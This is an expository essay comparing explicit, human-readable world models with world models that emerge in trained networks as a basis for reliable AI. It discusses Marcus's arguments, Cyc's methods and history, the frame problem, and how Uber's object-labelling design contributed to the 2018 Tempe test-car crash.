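# Explicit and emergent world models as a basis for reliable AI

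## What a world model is, and the case for writing one down

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a representation of the things in some domain and how they change, which a system uses to predict what will happen or choose what to do. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting. Researchers now disagree about what kind of world model an AI system must have before people can rely on it. Some hold that it must be explicit, a set of records of objects, causes and time that a person could inspect. Others expect large systems to form the models they need during training, and point out that models written by hand tend to fail in situations they don't cover.

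A navigation program contains a small, explicit world model. The program stores a graph with a point for each junction and a link for each stretch of street, and each link has a direction and a driving time. It also stores the car's location. Its rule for change is that a car that takes the link from junction A to junction B is then at B. To plan a trip, the program searches the graph for the route with the shortest total driving time. If the city closes a street, someone deletes one link, and every later route avoids that street, including routes nobody has requested before. A program that stored only a long list of good routes might give the same directions on most days, but it would have no single entry to delete when a street closed.

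The term "world model" has several meanings, and not all of them resemble the street graph. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (June 2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asks for persistent, stable and updatable representations of a set of entities, like a database or the physics engine of a video game. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, accepts any learned representation that captures something of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. In mathematical usage, the term can mean the transition function p(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ from the current state s and the chosen action a. Marcus doubts that such a function is enough for general intelligence, though he grants that much depends on what counts as a state.

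Because the term is used loosely, the claim that language models have no world model can be true in Marcus's sense and false in Zhu's, even for the same system. 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, reports the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's complaint that "world model" has become a label for whatever current AI lacks.

### Who made the model, and what form it has

The debate often conflates two questions. The first is whether people wrote the model or training produced it. The second is whether the model is a separate part of the system that someone can read or a pattern spread through the system's internals.

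A neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. Training sets the weights. An algorithm runs many examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, while the activations, the numbers the units produce, change with each input. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word or word fragment in a text. If it represents cities and the roads between them, that representation is a by-product of training, since nobody enters a table of cities. Such a representation is called an emergent world model, and it is spread across the network's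 weights and activations.

Four systems show how the two questions come apart.

| System | Who made the model | Form of the model |
|---|---|---|
| The board inside a chess program | Programmers | Separate and readable: a record of which piece stands on which square |
| A learned simulator, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action | Training | Separate, but its states are often lists of numbers without labels |
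| A language model | Training | Patterns spread through weights and activations |
| A program that a language model writes to describe a game or a machine | A trained network | Separate and readable: ordinary code |

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) classes learned simulators as explicit world models because a planner can run them forward as a distinct component. This is a reasonable use of the word, but people may still be unable to read such a component. For assessing reliability, it is more useful to call a world model explicit only if people can also read, edit and check it.

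An explicit model can be learned from data instead of written by people. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a system that Case and Danger built in 2026 without a neural network. It searches through small programs and keeps those that compress the example data best. On the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples, it scored 13.33 percent at a cost of $0.000035 per task. A person can read every program the search finds, though people wrote only the pattern-matchers that guide the search, not the programs themselves. Objections to hand-written models therefore don't necessarily apply to all readable models.

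### What "reliable" can mean

A reliability claim is a statement about how a system will behave over some range of conditions, together with the evidence for it. People use the term for at least three different claims.

A system has *good average performance* if it errs on no more than, say, one in a hundred cases drawn from some source. A large enough test sample supports this claim, but only for cases from the same source. The error rate may no longer hold under distribution shift, when the conditions of use differ from those of training or testing. An average can also hide where the errors fall. A route planner that is right 99 percent of the time could be wrong on every trip across one bridge.

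*A bound over a stated range of conditions* is a claim that the system will not do a certain thing, such as send a car the wrong way down a one-way street, in any case within the range. One counterexample refutes the claim. Sampling cannot establish it when the range is large, so someone has to check every case or prove it from a description of the system and its surroundings.

An explicit world model lets an engineer *find and correct the cause of an error*. After a bad route, the engineer can find the faulty link in the graph, fix it, and say which other routes the fix will change. This is possible even if the system errs often, and might not be possible in a system that almost never errs.

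The street graph helps with all of these, but most with correction. It also lets a programmer prove that the search never uses a link against its direction. However, the proof doesn't show that the graph matches the actual streets. If the graph has a one-way street backwards, the program will send the car the wrong way even though the proof is valid.

### The argument for explicit models

Marcus has argued for explicit models for many years, most fully in *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020). *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) adds a list of what a trustworthy system should be able to do. The combined argument of these two papers and the 2025 essay is roughly as follows.

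1. To reason dependably about a changing situation, a system needs stable records of the entities in it, which it updates as things happen.
2. A system should start out with frameworks for objects, space, time and causation, because it will learn the rest badly without them.
3. Networks trained on data alone acquire neither the records nor the frameworks.
4. So people cannot rely on such networks, least of all when conditions differ from the training data.

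Marcus illustrated the need for records with examples from the language models of the day. A user told GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, that some clothes were at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked up, then asked where they were. The model answered "at my mom's house." Google's chatbot Meena named the same band as its favorite and its least favorite within a few lines. Each reply was the right kind of thing, a place or a band, but the model had not kept track of the particular fact. Current models handle such questions easily, so the examples are now more useful for explaining the premise than for supporting the claim about networks.

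On this view, a system needs rules that hold for any entity as well as records. Marcus calls these rules operations over variables. He illustrates the need for them with a small network that was trained to copy binary numbers from input to output. The training examples were all even numbers, so the last digit was always 0. The trained network copied new even numbers correctly, but given 1111 it returned 1110. The unit for the last digit had its own weights, and nothing in training pushed them to output a 1. Adding layers or units did not help. The rule f(x) = x covers odd numbers without any training, because x stands for any number.

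If the designer in the same example had made all the digits share one set of weights, the network would have treated the last digit like the others. Such a built-in assumption gives the network an inductive bias, a tendency to favor some answers when the data leave several open. Marcus cites the precedent of convolution, with which the computer scientist Yann LeCun built into an image-reading network the assumption that a shape is the same wherever it appears. Marcus wants to build in richer assumptions. With Ernest Davis and Noah Frazier-Logue, he wrote general axioms about containers, for instance that distinct objects do not overlap in space and that a closed container completely surrounds a cavity. A robot might use such axioms to work out that water can leave a lidded kettle only through the spout, even if it had never seen a kettle of that shape.

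Marcus expects a robust system to learn most of its knowledge rather than have people write it all by hand, because the world keeps changing and each new gadget brings causal facts that no one could have entered in advance. He regards Cyc, the decades-long project to write common sense down in logic, as a disappointment. He wants people to supply a starting framework and machinery for handling symbols. The system would then build its own records from text or video, though he admitted in 2020 that nobody knew how to automate this.

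Doug Lenat, who founded Cyc, and Marcus shifted the emphasis from getting answers right to showing where they come from. They argue that training makes language models produce plausible output, which is often but not always correct. Of the 16 abilities they list, explanation bears most directly on reliability. The system should be able to show every step behind an answer and the source of each fact or rule it used, so that a person can audit all the reasoning. It should also be able to revise old conclusions when new information arrives and, in critical uses, tell people that it has done so. Lenat and Marcus concede that inference is very slow in a logic rich enough to express whatever English can express, unless one finds ways around the problem. They propose a hybrid of language models and formal reasoning. Their case is strongest for the claim about finding and correcting errors. An audit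 trail doesn't show how often the system is wrong, and an answer can be false even when every step is valid, because the reasoning may start from a false rule.

The argument does not need its second premise. If dependable reasoning needs stable records and trained networks never acquire them, the conclusion follows whether or not anyone builds in a framework for space and time. Marcus proposes built-in frameworks as a remedy, but someone could accept the need for records and still expect training to supply the rest.

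The argument therefore depends on the claim that networks do not acquire records, and this claim is where the questions of origin and form get confused. Marcus observed in 2025 that no one can point to the place inside a language model where its knowledge of a given person is stored, which is an observation about form. He also made the much larger claim that language models never induce proper world models of anything, which concerns whether the models exist. His evidence was behavioral, such as illegal chess moves and ChatGPT describing the American actor Harry Shearer as British when Shearer's Wikipedia page lists his birthplace as Los Angeles. Errors like these show that whatever the network has is not stable enough, but they do not settle whether it has nothing. Marcus allowed one possible exception, a network trained on the board game Othello.

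Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* challenges the premise that dependable reasoning needs such records. It suggests that people do not have tidy world models either, only messy habits of thought that approximate one when they work well. If so, people reason fairly dependably without what Marcus says dependability requires. Marcus could answer that a world model may be incomplete and inaccurate as long as it is stable, but the strength of that answer depends largely on how stable human models are.

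### Models from prediction, and models from the senses

The opposing position is that prediction at sufficient scale produces the needed models. Suppose a network is trained on millions of descriptions of car trips to predict the next junction. It cannot memorize every possible trip, but an internal encoding of the streets would let it predict trips it has never seen. Training favors whatever lowers the error, so it may well favor the encoding. According to Quanta Magazine, Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and Chris Olah took it as obvious that language models contain something like Craik's small-scale model. Quanta also reported that Google DeepMind and OpenAI were betting that video, 3D simulations and other data beyond text would produce fuller models. A related view, the "bitter lesson," is that general methods using more computation eventually outperform methods that build in human knowledge.

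Zhu makes the idea more exact by treating an agent's history as one long sequence that alternates between observations and actions. A network trained to predict the next item learns how to act from predicting actions. From predicting observations, it learns what follows from an action, which is a world model in the sense of a transition function. But training favors anything that predicts well on the training data, and a large collection of local shortcuts may predict about as well as a coherent model of the world. Zhu therefore warns that ordinary language training does not guarantee good predictions under unfamiliar interventions or over long stretches of time. The argument that prediction leads to a world model best supports a claim of good average performance. By itself, it gives no bound on error and no obvious way to correct a particular mistake.

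LeCun agrees with Marcus that language models are not the way to real intelligence, and with the other camp that a system should learn its world model. But he thinks the system should learn it by watching the world and use it to plan. 蒋 reports that LeCun cannot imagine calling a system an agent if it is unable to foresee the consequences of its actions. LeCun also rejects predicting every pixel of the next video frame. 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* put this theme in its headline for his talk at a computer vision conference in September 2026.

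The alternative is to predict in a compressed space. An encoder turns each observation into a list of numbers, z, and a second network predicts what z will become after a given action. To plan, the system tries sequences of actions in the model and picks the one whose predicted final z is closest to the goal's z. It carries out only the first action, then takes a new observation and replans, so that small prediction errors do not accumulate. A known failure in training is what Zhu calls representation collapse, in which the encoder can give nearly the same z to every observation. This makes prediction trivially easy and useless, so designers need some way to keep the values spread out. A model of this kind is a separate part, and engineers can compare its predictions with what actually happens, but they cannot go into it and correct a particular wrong fact, such as one about a bridge.

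### Where the positions stand in 2026

LeCun has left Meta and founded a company, AMI, to build these models. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), AMI has a reported $1 billion in seed funding, and LeCun told a Paris audience in July that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence.

In September, ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC-AGI tests, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments, and 99 percent with a different software harness around it. Astra wrote itself compact symbolic notes on the current level, the lengths and orientation of the mechanisms, and which control did what. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" because the system was explicitly building and using symbolic world models. The result supported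 the case for emergent world models at least as well, because a product of large-scale training had written the notes. The claim that such systems *never* form explicit models of a new situation now looks hard to maintain. It is still in doubt whether they form them whenever they need to, and Marcus said the key question was how robust the ability is. In November, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) still cited unreliability as a weakness of language models.

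The notes could also help engineers correct errors, but an engineer can trace a bad move to a wrong entry only if that entry produced the move. Marcus pointed out that outsiders know little about how Astra works inside, and that it appeared to be harder to monitor than earlier systems.

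## Cyc: common sense written by hand

Many of the most successful AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s were expert systems, which applied if-then rules that programmers had collected from specialists. MYCIN, written at Stanford in the 1970s, used several hundred such rules to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. In a 1979 evaluation on ten meningitis cases, outside specialists rated MYCIN's treatment acceptable 65 percent of the time, slightly above the best score of any Stanford faculty specialist in the comparison. But MYCIN could also miss obvious problems. The computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out in 1983 that it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably have died long before then. Lenat, who began work on Cyc in 1984, liked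 to describe a medical program that diagnosed his rusty car with measles because it had reddish spots.

McCarthy called such programs brittle. They were hard to extend beyond the cases their designers had in mind, and they usually gave no sign when a case fell outside those cases. MYCIN's score was therefore evidence of good average performance on infections like the ones in the test, but very little evidence of how it would perform on others.

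Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, blamed brittleness on missing background knowledge. For example, a medical program might well contain the rule that if a doctor asks a patient "Do you have x?" and the patient says yes, then the patient has x. The rule fails when patients lie, so a programmer might add an exception for drug use, family insanity and other things people lie about. The list will probably be incomplete, and it will go out of date as customs change. The rule looks sensible to people because they already know what doctors and symptoms are. The program has only labels, and it would run exactly as before if someone replaced them with codes, so that the rule read "if F083(A, B, C) returns D, conclude F002(B, C)."

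The proposed solution was to connect the labels to general knowledge. Suppose someone classifies the doctor's question as a kind of querying, which involves communicating and remembering. General entries already state that communication works only if the listener understands and the speaker wants to communicate, and that remembering can be inaccurate. The program can negate these conditions to generate exceptions to the medical rule, so nobody has to think of them while writing it. For this rule, the exceptions are that the patient misunderstood the question, didn't want to tell the truth, or misremembered.

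Reference books leave out most of this knowledge because their writers assume readers already have it. Someone who reads that Napoleon died on St. Helena and that Wellington was saddened will infer that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. Lenat's team planned to encode about 400 very different articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, along with the knowledge needed to understand them. A larger staff would then add about 30,000 more articles by copying and editing existing entries. In 1985, each new article required dozens of new common-sense entries. Lenat and colleagues expected this number to fall to about one for every ten articles, and said that if it didn't, that would be an interesting finding about common sense.

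### How Cyc reasons

Cyc's knowledge consists of assertions about terms. A term names a thing or a category, such as surgeons, and an assertion is a statement such as "surgeons are doctors." Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, counted roughly 100,000 terms and a million assertions. Some were facts that would sound odd said aloud, such as that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter but half a table is not a table. A general assertion can replace many specific ones. Cyc had about a thousand occupations, and one statement that occupations are separate unless one is a kind of the other replaced a million statements like "surgeons are rarely masons."

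Most everyday assertions are true only under unstated assumptions. You can usually see people's noses, but not in total darkness. Cyc therefore places each assertion in one or more contexts, which are sets of assertions with shared assumptions. To use the statement about noses in another context, the program must also bring in the assumption that there is enough light, which is false in a context where it is dark. Contexts also let Cyc store both facts about vampires in a novel and the fact that vampires don't exist. Assertions must be consistent within a context, but the knowledge base as a whole can contain contradictions.

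An inference engine combines assertions to answer questions. Lenat and Marcus work through the case of a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? Call the parent p, the daughter d and the event e. In slightly simplified form, with ∧ for "and" and → for "implies," the argument needs these rules:

1. Daughter(x, y) → Child(x, y). If y is x's daughter, y is x's child.
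2. Child(x, y) → Loves(x, y). People love their children.
3. FirstStep(y, e) → Achievement(y, e). A first step is an achievement.
4. Sees(x, e) → Knows(x, e). People know about events they see.
5. Loves(x, y) ∧ Achievement(y, e) ∧ Knows(x, e) → Happy(x, e).
6. Happy(x, e) → Smiles(x, e).

The facts of the situation are Daughter(p, d), FirstStep(d, e) and Sees(p, e). Rules 1 and 2 give Loves(p, d), rule 3 gives Achievement(d, e), and rule 4 gives Knows(p, e). Rule 5 then gives Happy(p, e), and rule 6 gives Smiles(p, e). In the original example, the engine starts by assuming that p is not smiling and combines this with the rules until it reaches a contradiction. Either way, the steps of the proof serve as the explanation.

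Each step is logically valid, but the conclusion is only probable, because some parents don't love their children and some happy people don't smile. Cyc treats such rules as true by default, using them unless it has a reason not to. Errors can build up over a long chain. If an argument had a hundred steps and each held 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, all of them would hold in about 37 percent of cases.

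Cyc originally attached a numerical certainty to each assertion. Lenat dropped most of these numbers because nobody knew the real probabilities, and builders of expert systems tended to adjust the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule override another. Cyc instead compares arguments for and against a conclusion, using statements that one assertion is more likely than another. This is probably more honest than inventing numbers, but it doesn't give users an error rate.

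### The frame problem

The first-step example involves a single moment, but reasoning about a series of actions raises another difficulty, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969. To prove that one person could get into a telephone conversation with another, they had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

Take a household robot with 10 possible actions and a model that contains 20 facts, such as whether the door is open and whether the lamp is on. Write Holds(LampOn, s) if the lamp is on in situation s, and Result(a, s) for the situation after action a. The effect of opening the door is easy to state:

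Holds(DoorOpen, Result(OpenDoor, s))

If the lamp was on beforehand, is it still on afterward? Nothing follows from this rule, because it doesn't mention the lamp. The programmer has to add a frame axiom:

Holds(LampOn, s) → Holds(LampOn, Result(OpenDoor, s))

With 10 actions and 20 facts, the model may need up to 200 statements about what does not change, one for each pair of an action and a fact. If each action changes two facts, it needs 180.

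In 1991 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter showed how to replace these with one successor-state axiom per fact, which lists everything that can make the fact true or false. With ↔ for "if and only if" and ∨ for "or," the axiom for the lamp might be:

Holds(LampOn, Result(a, s)) ↔ a = SwitchOn ∨ (Holds(LampOn, s) ∧ a ≠ SwitchOff)

Opening the door is neither SwitchOn nor SwitchOff, so the lamp stays as it was. Twenty axioms now replace the 180 or more. However, each axiom is correct only if it lists every cause. If the robot can unplug the lamp, or the power fails, the lamp axiom gives a wrong answer.

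An even shorter option is a default rule that every fact persists unless there is a reason to think it changed. But this rule can permit too many conclusions. In a famous example from the 1980s by Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a victim. We expect the victim to die, but a program that only minimizes the number of unexplained changes can just as well conclude that the gun became unloaded during the wait and the victim survived, because each story contains exactly one exception to persistence. Later methods avoid this by requiring a cause for each change. Lenat and Marcus describe a graded version of persistence, in which someone who owns a house today probably owned it two years ago, but the likelihood falls over time and changes at events such as a divorce.

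These methods largely solve the problem of writing the model down compactly. Philosophers, notably Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor, took the frame problem to include the wider question of how a system with a great deal of knowledge can find the few facts that matter without checking all the others. Dennett imagined a robot that must pull a wagon out of a room before a bomb explodes. The robot starts working out the consequences of pulling the wagon, and the bomb goes off just after it has proved that the walls won't change color. A successor-state axiom would let the robot prove this faster, but wouldn't stop it from considering irrelevant questions like this one.

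Cyc faced this difficulty on a very large scale. According to Lenat and Marcus, a single round of reasoning from everything in it could produce tens of billions of new conclusions. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) recalls that Lenat seemed at first to think the main problem was finding correct inferences.

### Dreyfus and Brooks

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that more rules would not solve the problem of relevance. If a system has a rule about which facts are relevant, it also needs a way to tell when that rule is relevant, and another rule for this would raise the same problem. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they mostly don't consult stored facts. Their skills, bodies and current concerns make some features of a situation stand out.

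Lenat's team ran into a related regress in its own work, since each common-sense fact seemed to need further facts to explain it. The team reported that the chain ended fairly quickly, in basic facts about human motivation, economics and everyday physics. This reasonably answers the worry that the knowledge base would need infinitely many entries, but it does little to answer Dreyfus, who asked how a system selects the right entry at the right moment. His argument has less force in a narrow domain, though. A route planner doesn't have to work out whether the color of a building matters, because its designers decided that in advance.

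In the late 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that robots could mostly do without a stored model. His slogan was that the world is its own best model. Brooks built robots from layers of simple behaviors, each connecting sensors fairly directly to motors. One layer might avoid obstacles while another made the robot wander around. One robot, Herbert, collected soda cans from offices at MIT. This approach avoids much of the frame problem, because a robot that can look at the lamp again doesn't need to infer that it is still on.

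But looking again only works for things the sensors can reach. It doesn't help with clothes left at the dry cleaner's, or with the likely results of an action nobody has taken yet. Early versions of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner from a company that Brooks co-founded, had no map of the room but cleaned floors well enough to sell. In 2015 the company added a version that built a map, which let the robot clean in orderly rows and resume where it had stopped to recharge.

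### What Cyc achieved

Lenat's forecasts for Cyc were specific enough to check. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) excerpts the main recent history of the project, a 2025 essay by Yuxi Liu. Liu puts the project's total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million.

| Year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | About 150 person-years to enter a one-volume encyclopedia | The team turned to writing down what encyclopedias leave out, and by 1995 had spent about 100 person-years on Cyc |
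| 1995 | High hopes that Cyc would understand language and learn within ten years | In 2023, staff still checked each new axiom by hand |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007, with help from the public | About 30 million by the early 2020s |

Judging Cyc by the ratio of 2,000 person-years to 150 would be unfair, because the 2,000 person-years cover far more than an encyclopedia. Cyc's developers later described the original plan as a series of ten-year efforts to enter knowledge, understand language and make discoveries, each taking 200 to 1,000 person-years. The total labor is within the range planned for the whole series, but most of it went into the first stage. Lenat had expected that with enough hand-written knowledge, Cyc could read text and learn the rest, but this never happened on the scale he forecast.

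Few outsiders were able to test the system. Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, visited in 1994 with a long list of questions. One gave the differences in height between Tom and Dick and between Dick and Harry, and asked how much taller Tom was than Harry, then whether Tom could be taller than himself. According to *CYC* (Stoffer, 2000), a student paper based on Pratt's reports, he never got the chance to ask his questions. Pratt found Cyc impressive as an experiment, but somewhat unstable and limited to a narrow range of behavior, and said his expectations had been too high. A single visit with no score is limited evidence, but it suggests that after ten years Cyc was not ready for a stranger to question it freely, which is the situation where common sense should help most.

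Some commercial uses of Cyc worked. At the Cleveland Clinic, it helped doctors find patients for clinical studies. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) gives the example of a search for patients who had bacteria after a pericardial window, a heart operation. By Liu's account, a doctor typed a query in restricted English, Cyc offered possible interpretations of its parts, and the doctor picked the intended ones. Cyc then assembled a formal query and could show the reasoning behind each result. Cyc also powered a database for the US government that held more than 200,000 assertions about terrorist groups and attacks. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) says that leaders at large healthcare, finance and energy companies trusted the product where their investments in machine learning had not been enough. This is the company's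 own account of its customers, but Cycorp did stay in business for decades.

Liu concludes that Cyc failed, and that its known commercial uses relied on standard methods from expert systems and database integration. Cyc does seem to have failed if the goal was general intelligence, since it missed Lenat's own milestones by decades. The claim about commercial uses is harder to settle. Lenat said in 2019 that the clinic's project needed about 120,000 new assertions, and that 95 percent of the assertions Cyc used to answer its queries were already in the knowledge base. If so, the project used Cyc's general knowledge, but it may not have needed to, because a small system written only for heart surgery might have answered the same queries. Some former employees made a similar complaint in unverified online comments, saying that staff often hand-coded a solution for a particular customer while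 Lenat believed the answers came from general principles.

Running the same application with and without the common-sense knowledge would test how much that knowledge contributes, but Cycorp does not seem to have published such a comparison. Davis and Marcus wrote in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. The secrecy makes it hard either to defend Lenat's more ambitious claims or to show that the general knowledge contributed nothing.

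### Which problems came from writing by hand

In 1997, the philosopher Jack Copeland warned in his review *CYC* that the project might collapse because its task was so difficult, leaving its basic assumptions untested. Something like this happened, but we can still separate the problems of writing the model by hand from those that any explicit model would share.

Coverage, cost and upkeep belong mainly to the first group. People had to notice each missing piece of knowledge, formalize it, generalize it and put it in the right context. Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams generally produced less in total because coordination became harder. Any change in the world, such as a new illness that patients prefer to hide, could also mean more work for the staff.

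Lenat accepted the work of writing common sense by hand because he saw no alternative. He gave the example of police who arrested demonstrators "because they feared violence," and argued that statistics about words could not settle whether "they" meant the police or the demonstrators. Language models trained on text now handle such sentences routinely, which is strong evidence against the claim that people must write down common sense before a machine can use it. This is not evidence against keeping some of that knowledge in readable form, and a language model could draft assertions for people to check.

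Slow inference, by contrast, comes from using a logic as expressive as English, whoever writes the assertions. To speed Cyc up, Lenat gave up completeness, the guarantee that the engine will eventually find every conclusion that follows, and the team added more than 1,100 specialized reasoners. One of them stores the results of long chains of location facts in advance, so that Cyc can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way instead of working through dozens of links. The general theorem prover remained as a last resort until around 2013, when the staff switched it off after noticing that it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. Because Cyc can miss conclusions that follow from its assertions, its failure to find a contradiction in a plan is only weak evidence that there is none.

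Exceptions are a problem for any readable rule about ordinary life. Cyc once concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after someone melted it. It had a correct rule that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but no rule that a statue depends on its shape. A machine that learned the first rule from examples could make the same mistake. Because Cyc's rules are readable, a person can add the missing one, though usually only after seeing the error.

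Choosing categories is perhaps the hardest of these problems to solve. When Lenat's team tried to enter the statement that grebes, a kind of water bird, have small wings, it found six things that "small" could mean, including small compared with a meterstick, with the wings of other water birds, or with the rest of the grebe's body. The team gave each meaning its own relation. Lenat later played down the harm from a poor choice of categories. A Japanese project had classed large trees as things with souls and small trees as things without, and he said this only meant that its staff had to state twice that trees need water. That is true as long as somebody notices the split and writes both rules. If they write only the rule for large trees, the system cannot conclude that a sapling needs water.

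## The 2018 Uber test-car crash: when the written categories did not fit

Poorly chosen categories caused Cyc to miss conclusions, and in a self-driving test car they contributed to a death. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had modified to drive itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong. The main account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software tracked her until the crash, but it never predicted her path correctly.

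### What the car's model contained

The car could drive itself only on routes that Uber had mapped in advance, down to the curbs and lane markings. The software added to this map the objects that the car's cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) detected. It gave each object one of four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other." Software of this kind usually learns from examples how to apply the labels, but people choose the labels and decide how the software should treat objects with each one.

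In Uber's design, the label determined what the car expected an object to do:

- A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane generally got the goal of continuing along that lane.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk got no goal. The software might still predict that the person would cross, based on measured velocity, but only if it kept classifying the object as a pedestrian.
- An "other" object got no goal either. The software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

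The software predicted a path by combining the goal with the object's tracking history, the places where the sensors had already detected it. When the label changed, the software stopped using the old history, even though those past positions were just as accurate whatever the object turned out to be.

### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Label | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
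| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, with no history after the change of label |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Traveling along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and traveling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, again with no history |
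| 2.5 | Bicycle | Traveling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; a one-second delay before braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The operator takes the steering wheel at 39 mph |

The sensors were working, and the system reported no faults during the trip. Accurate readings could still lead to a wrong prediction. Suppose the lidar finds an object 20 feet to the left of the car's path and, one second later, 16 feet to the left. From the two readings, the software can calculate that the object is approaching at 4 feet per second and will reach the path in another four seconds. If the software changes the object's label between the readings and drops the first, it can't calculate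 a velocity from the one position it has left.

This happened to Herzberg repeatedly. When a vehicle or bicycle label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software wrongly expected her to travel along the lane she was crossing, the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it treated her as stationary and planned to pass her on the right, the direction she was walking. It recognized an emergency only when she was already in front of the car.

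By then the car could not stop in time within its braking limits. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², about 0.7 g, or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary violent maneuvers, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake up to its limits only if this could prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

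Braking could increase by at most 5 m/s³, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its hardest permitted braking, but only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. By a rough calculation, it needed about 140 feet to stop from 45 mph within these limits. It was about 150 feet away 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane. A correct prediction then might have let the car stop just in time.

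### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds until about one second before the crash. The agency concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

The NTSB also held that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed to the crash. Uber had assessed risks poorly, rarely checked what its operators were doing, and taken too little account of automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. Fortune (2019) reported that the company had cut its test crews from two people to one less than five months earlier, and that its self-driving unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. Uber also had the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic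 braking disabled whenever its own system was driving. The NTSB listed two other contributing factors, Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects to naming the operator as the probable cause. The vehicle had completed the test route 72 times without trouble, and Green argues that a loss of vigilance was inevitable. The objection is fair if the purpose of naming a cause is to prevent the next crash. Uber knew its software was unfinished and relied on the operator as the main safeguard against its errors. The wrong predictions were dangerous largely because the company had weakened that safeguard and turned off another.

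### How far the explicit model was to blame

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, states that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." Cyc had the same coverage problem. A person pushing a bicycle across the middle of a block looks partly like a cyclist and moves like a pedestrian, and even if the system classified the person as a pedestrian, Uber's rules had no goal for a pedestrian there. Engineers could add a category for people pushing bicycles, but the next case might be someone pushing a wheelchair or dragging a mattress. A predictor trained on recordings of real traffic could learn that people cross in the middle of the block without anyone listing the possibility, provided the recordings contained enough examples.

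Uber's software dropped an object's history and treated unknown objects as stationary, but an explicit model does not have to do either. With the same four labels, the software could have kept every past position and assumed that a moving object would keep moving. The crash is therefore strong evidence against Uber's model but weaker evidence against explicit models in general.

The explicit structure also made the fault unusually easy to find. The car had recorded its labels and predicted paths as separate values, so investigators could see which rule gave the wrong answer and when. Uber's engineers then changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed. They also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to soften a collision, let braking increase faster, at up to 20 m/s³, and left Volvo's safety systems on.

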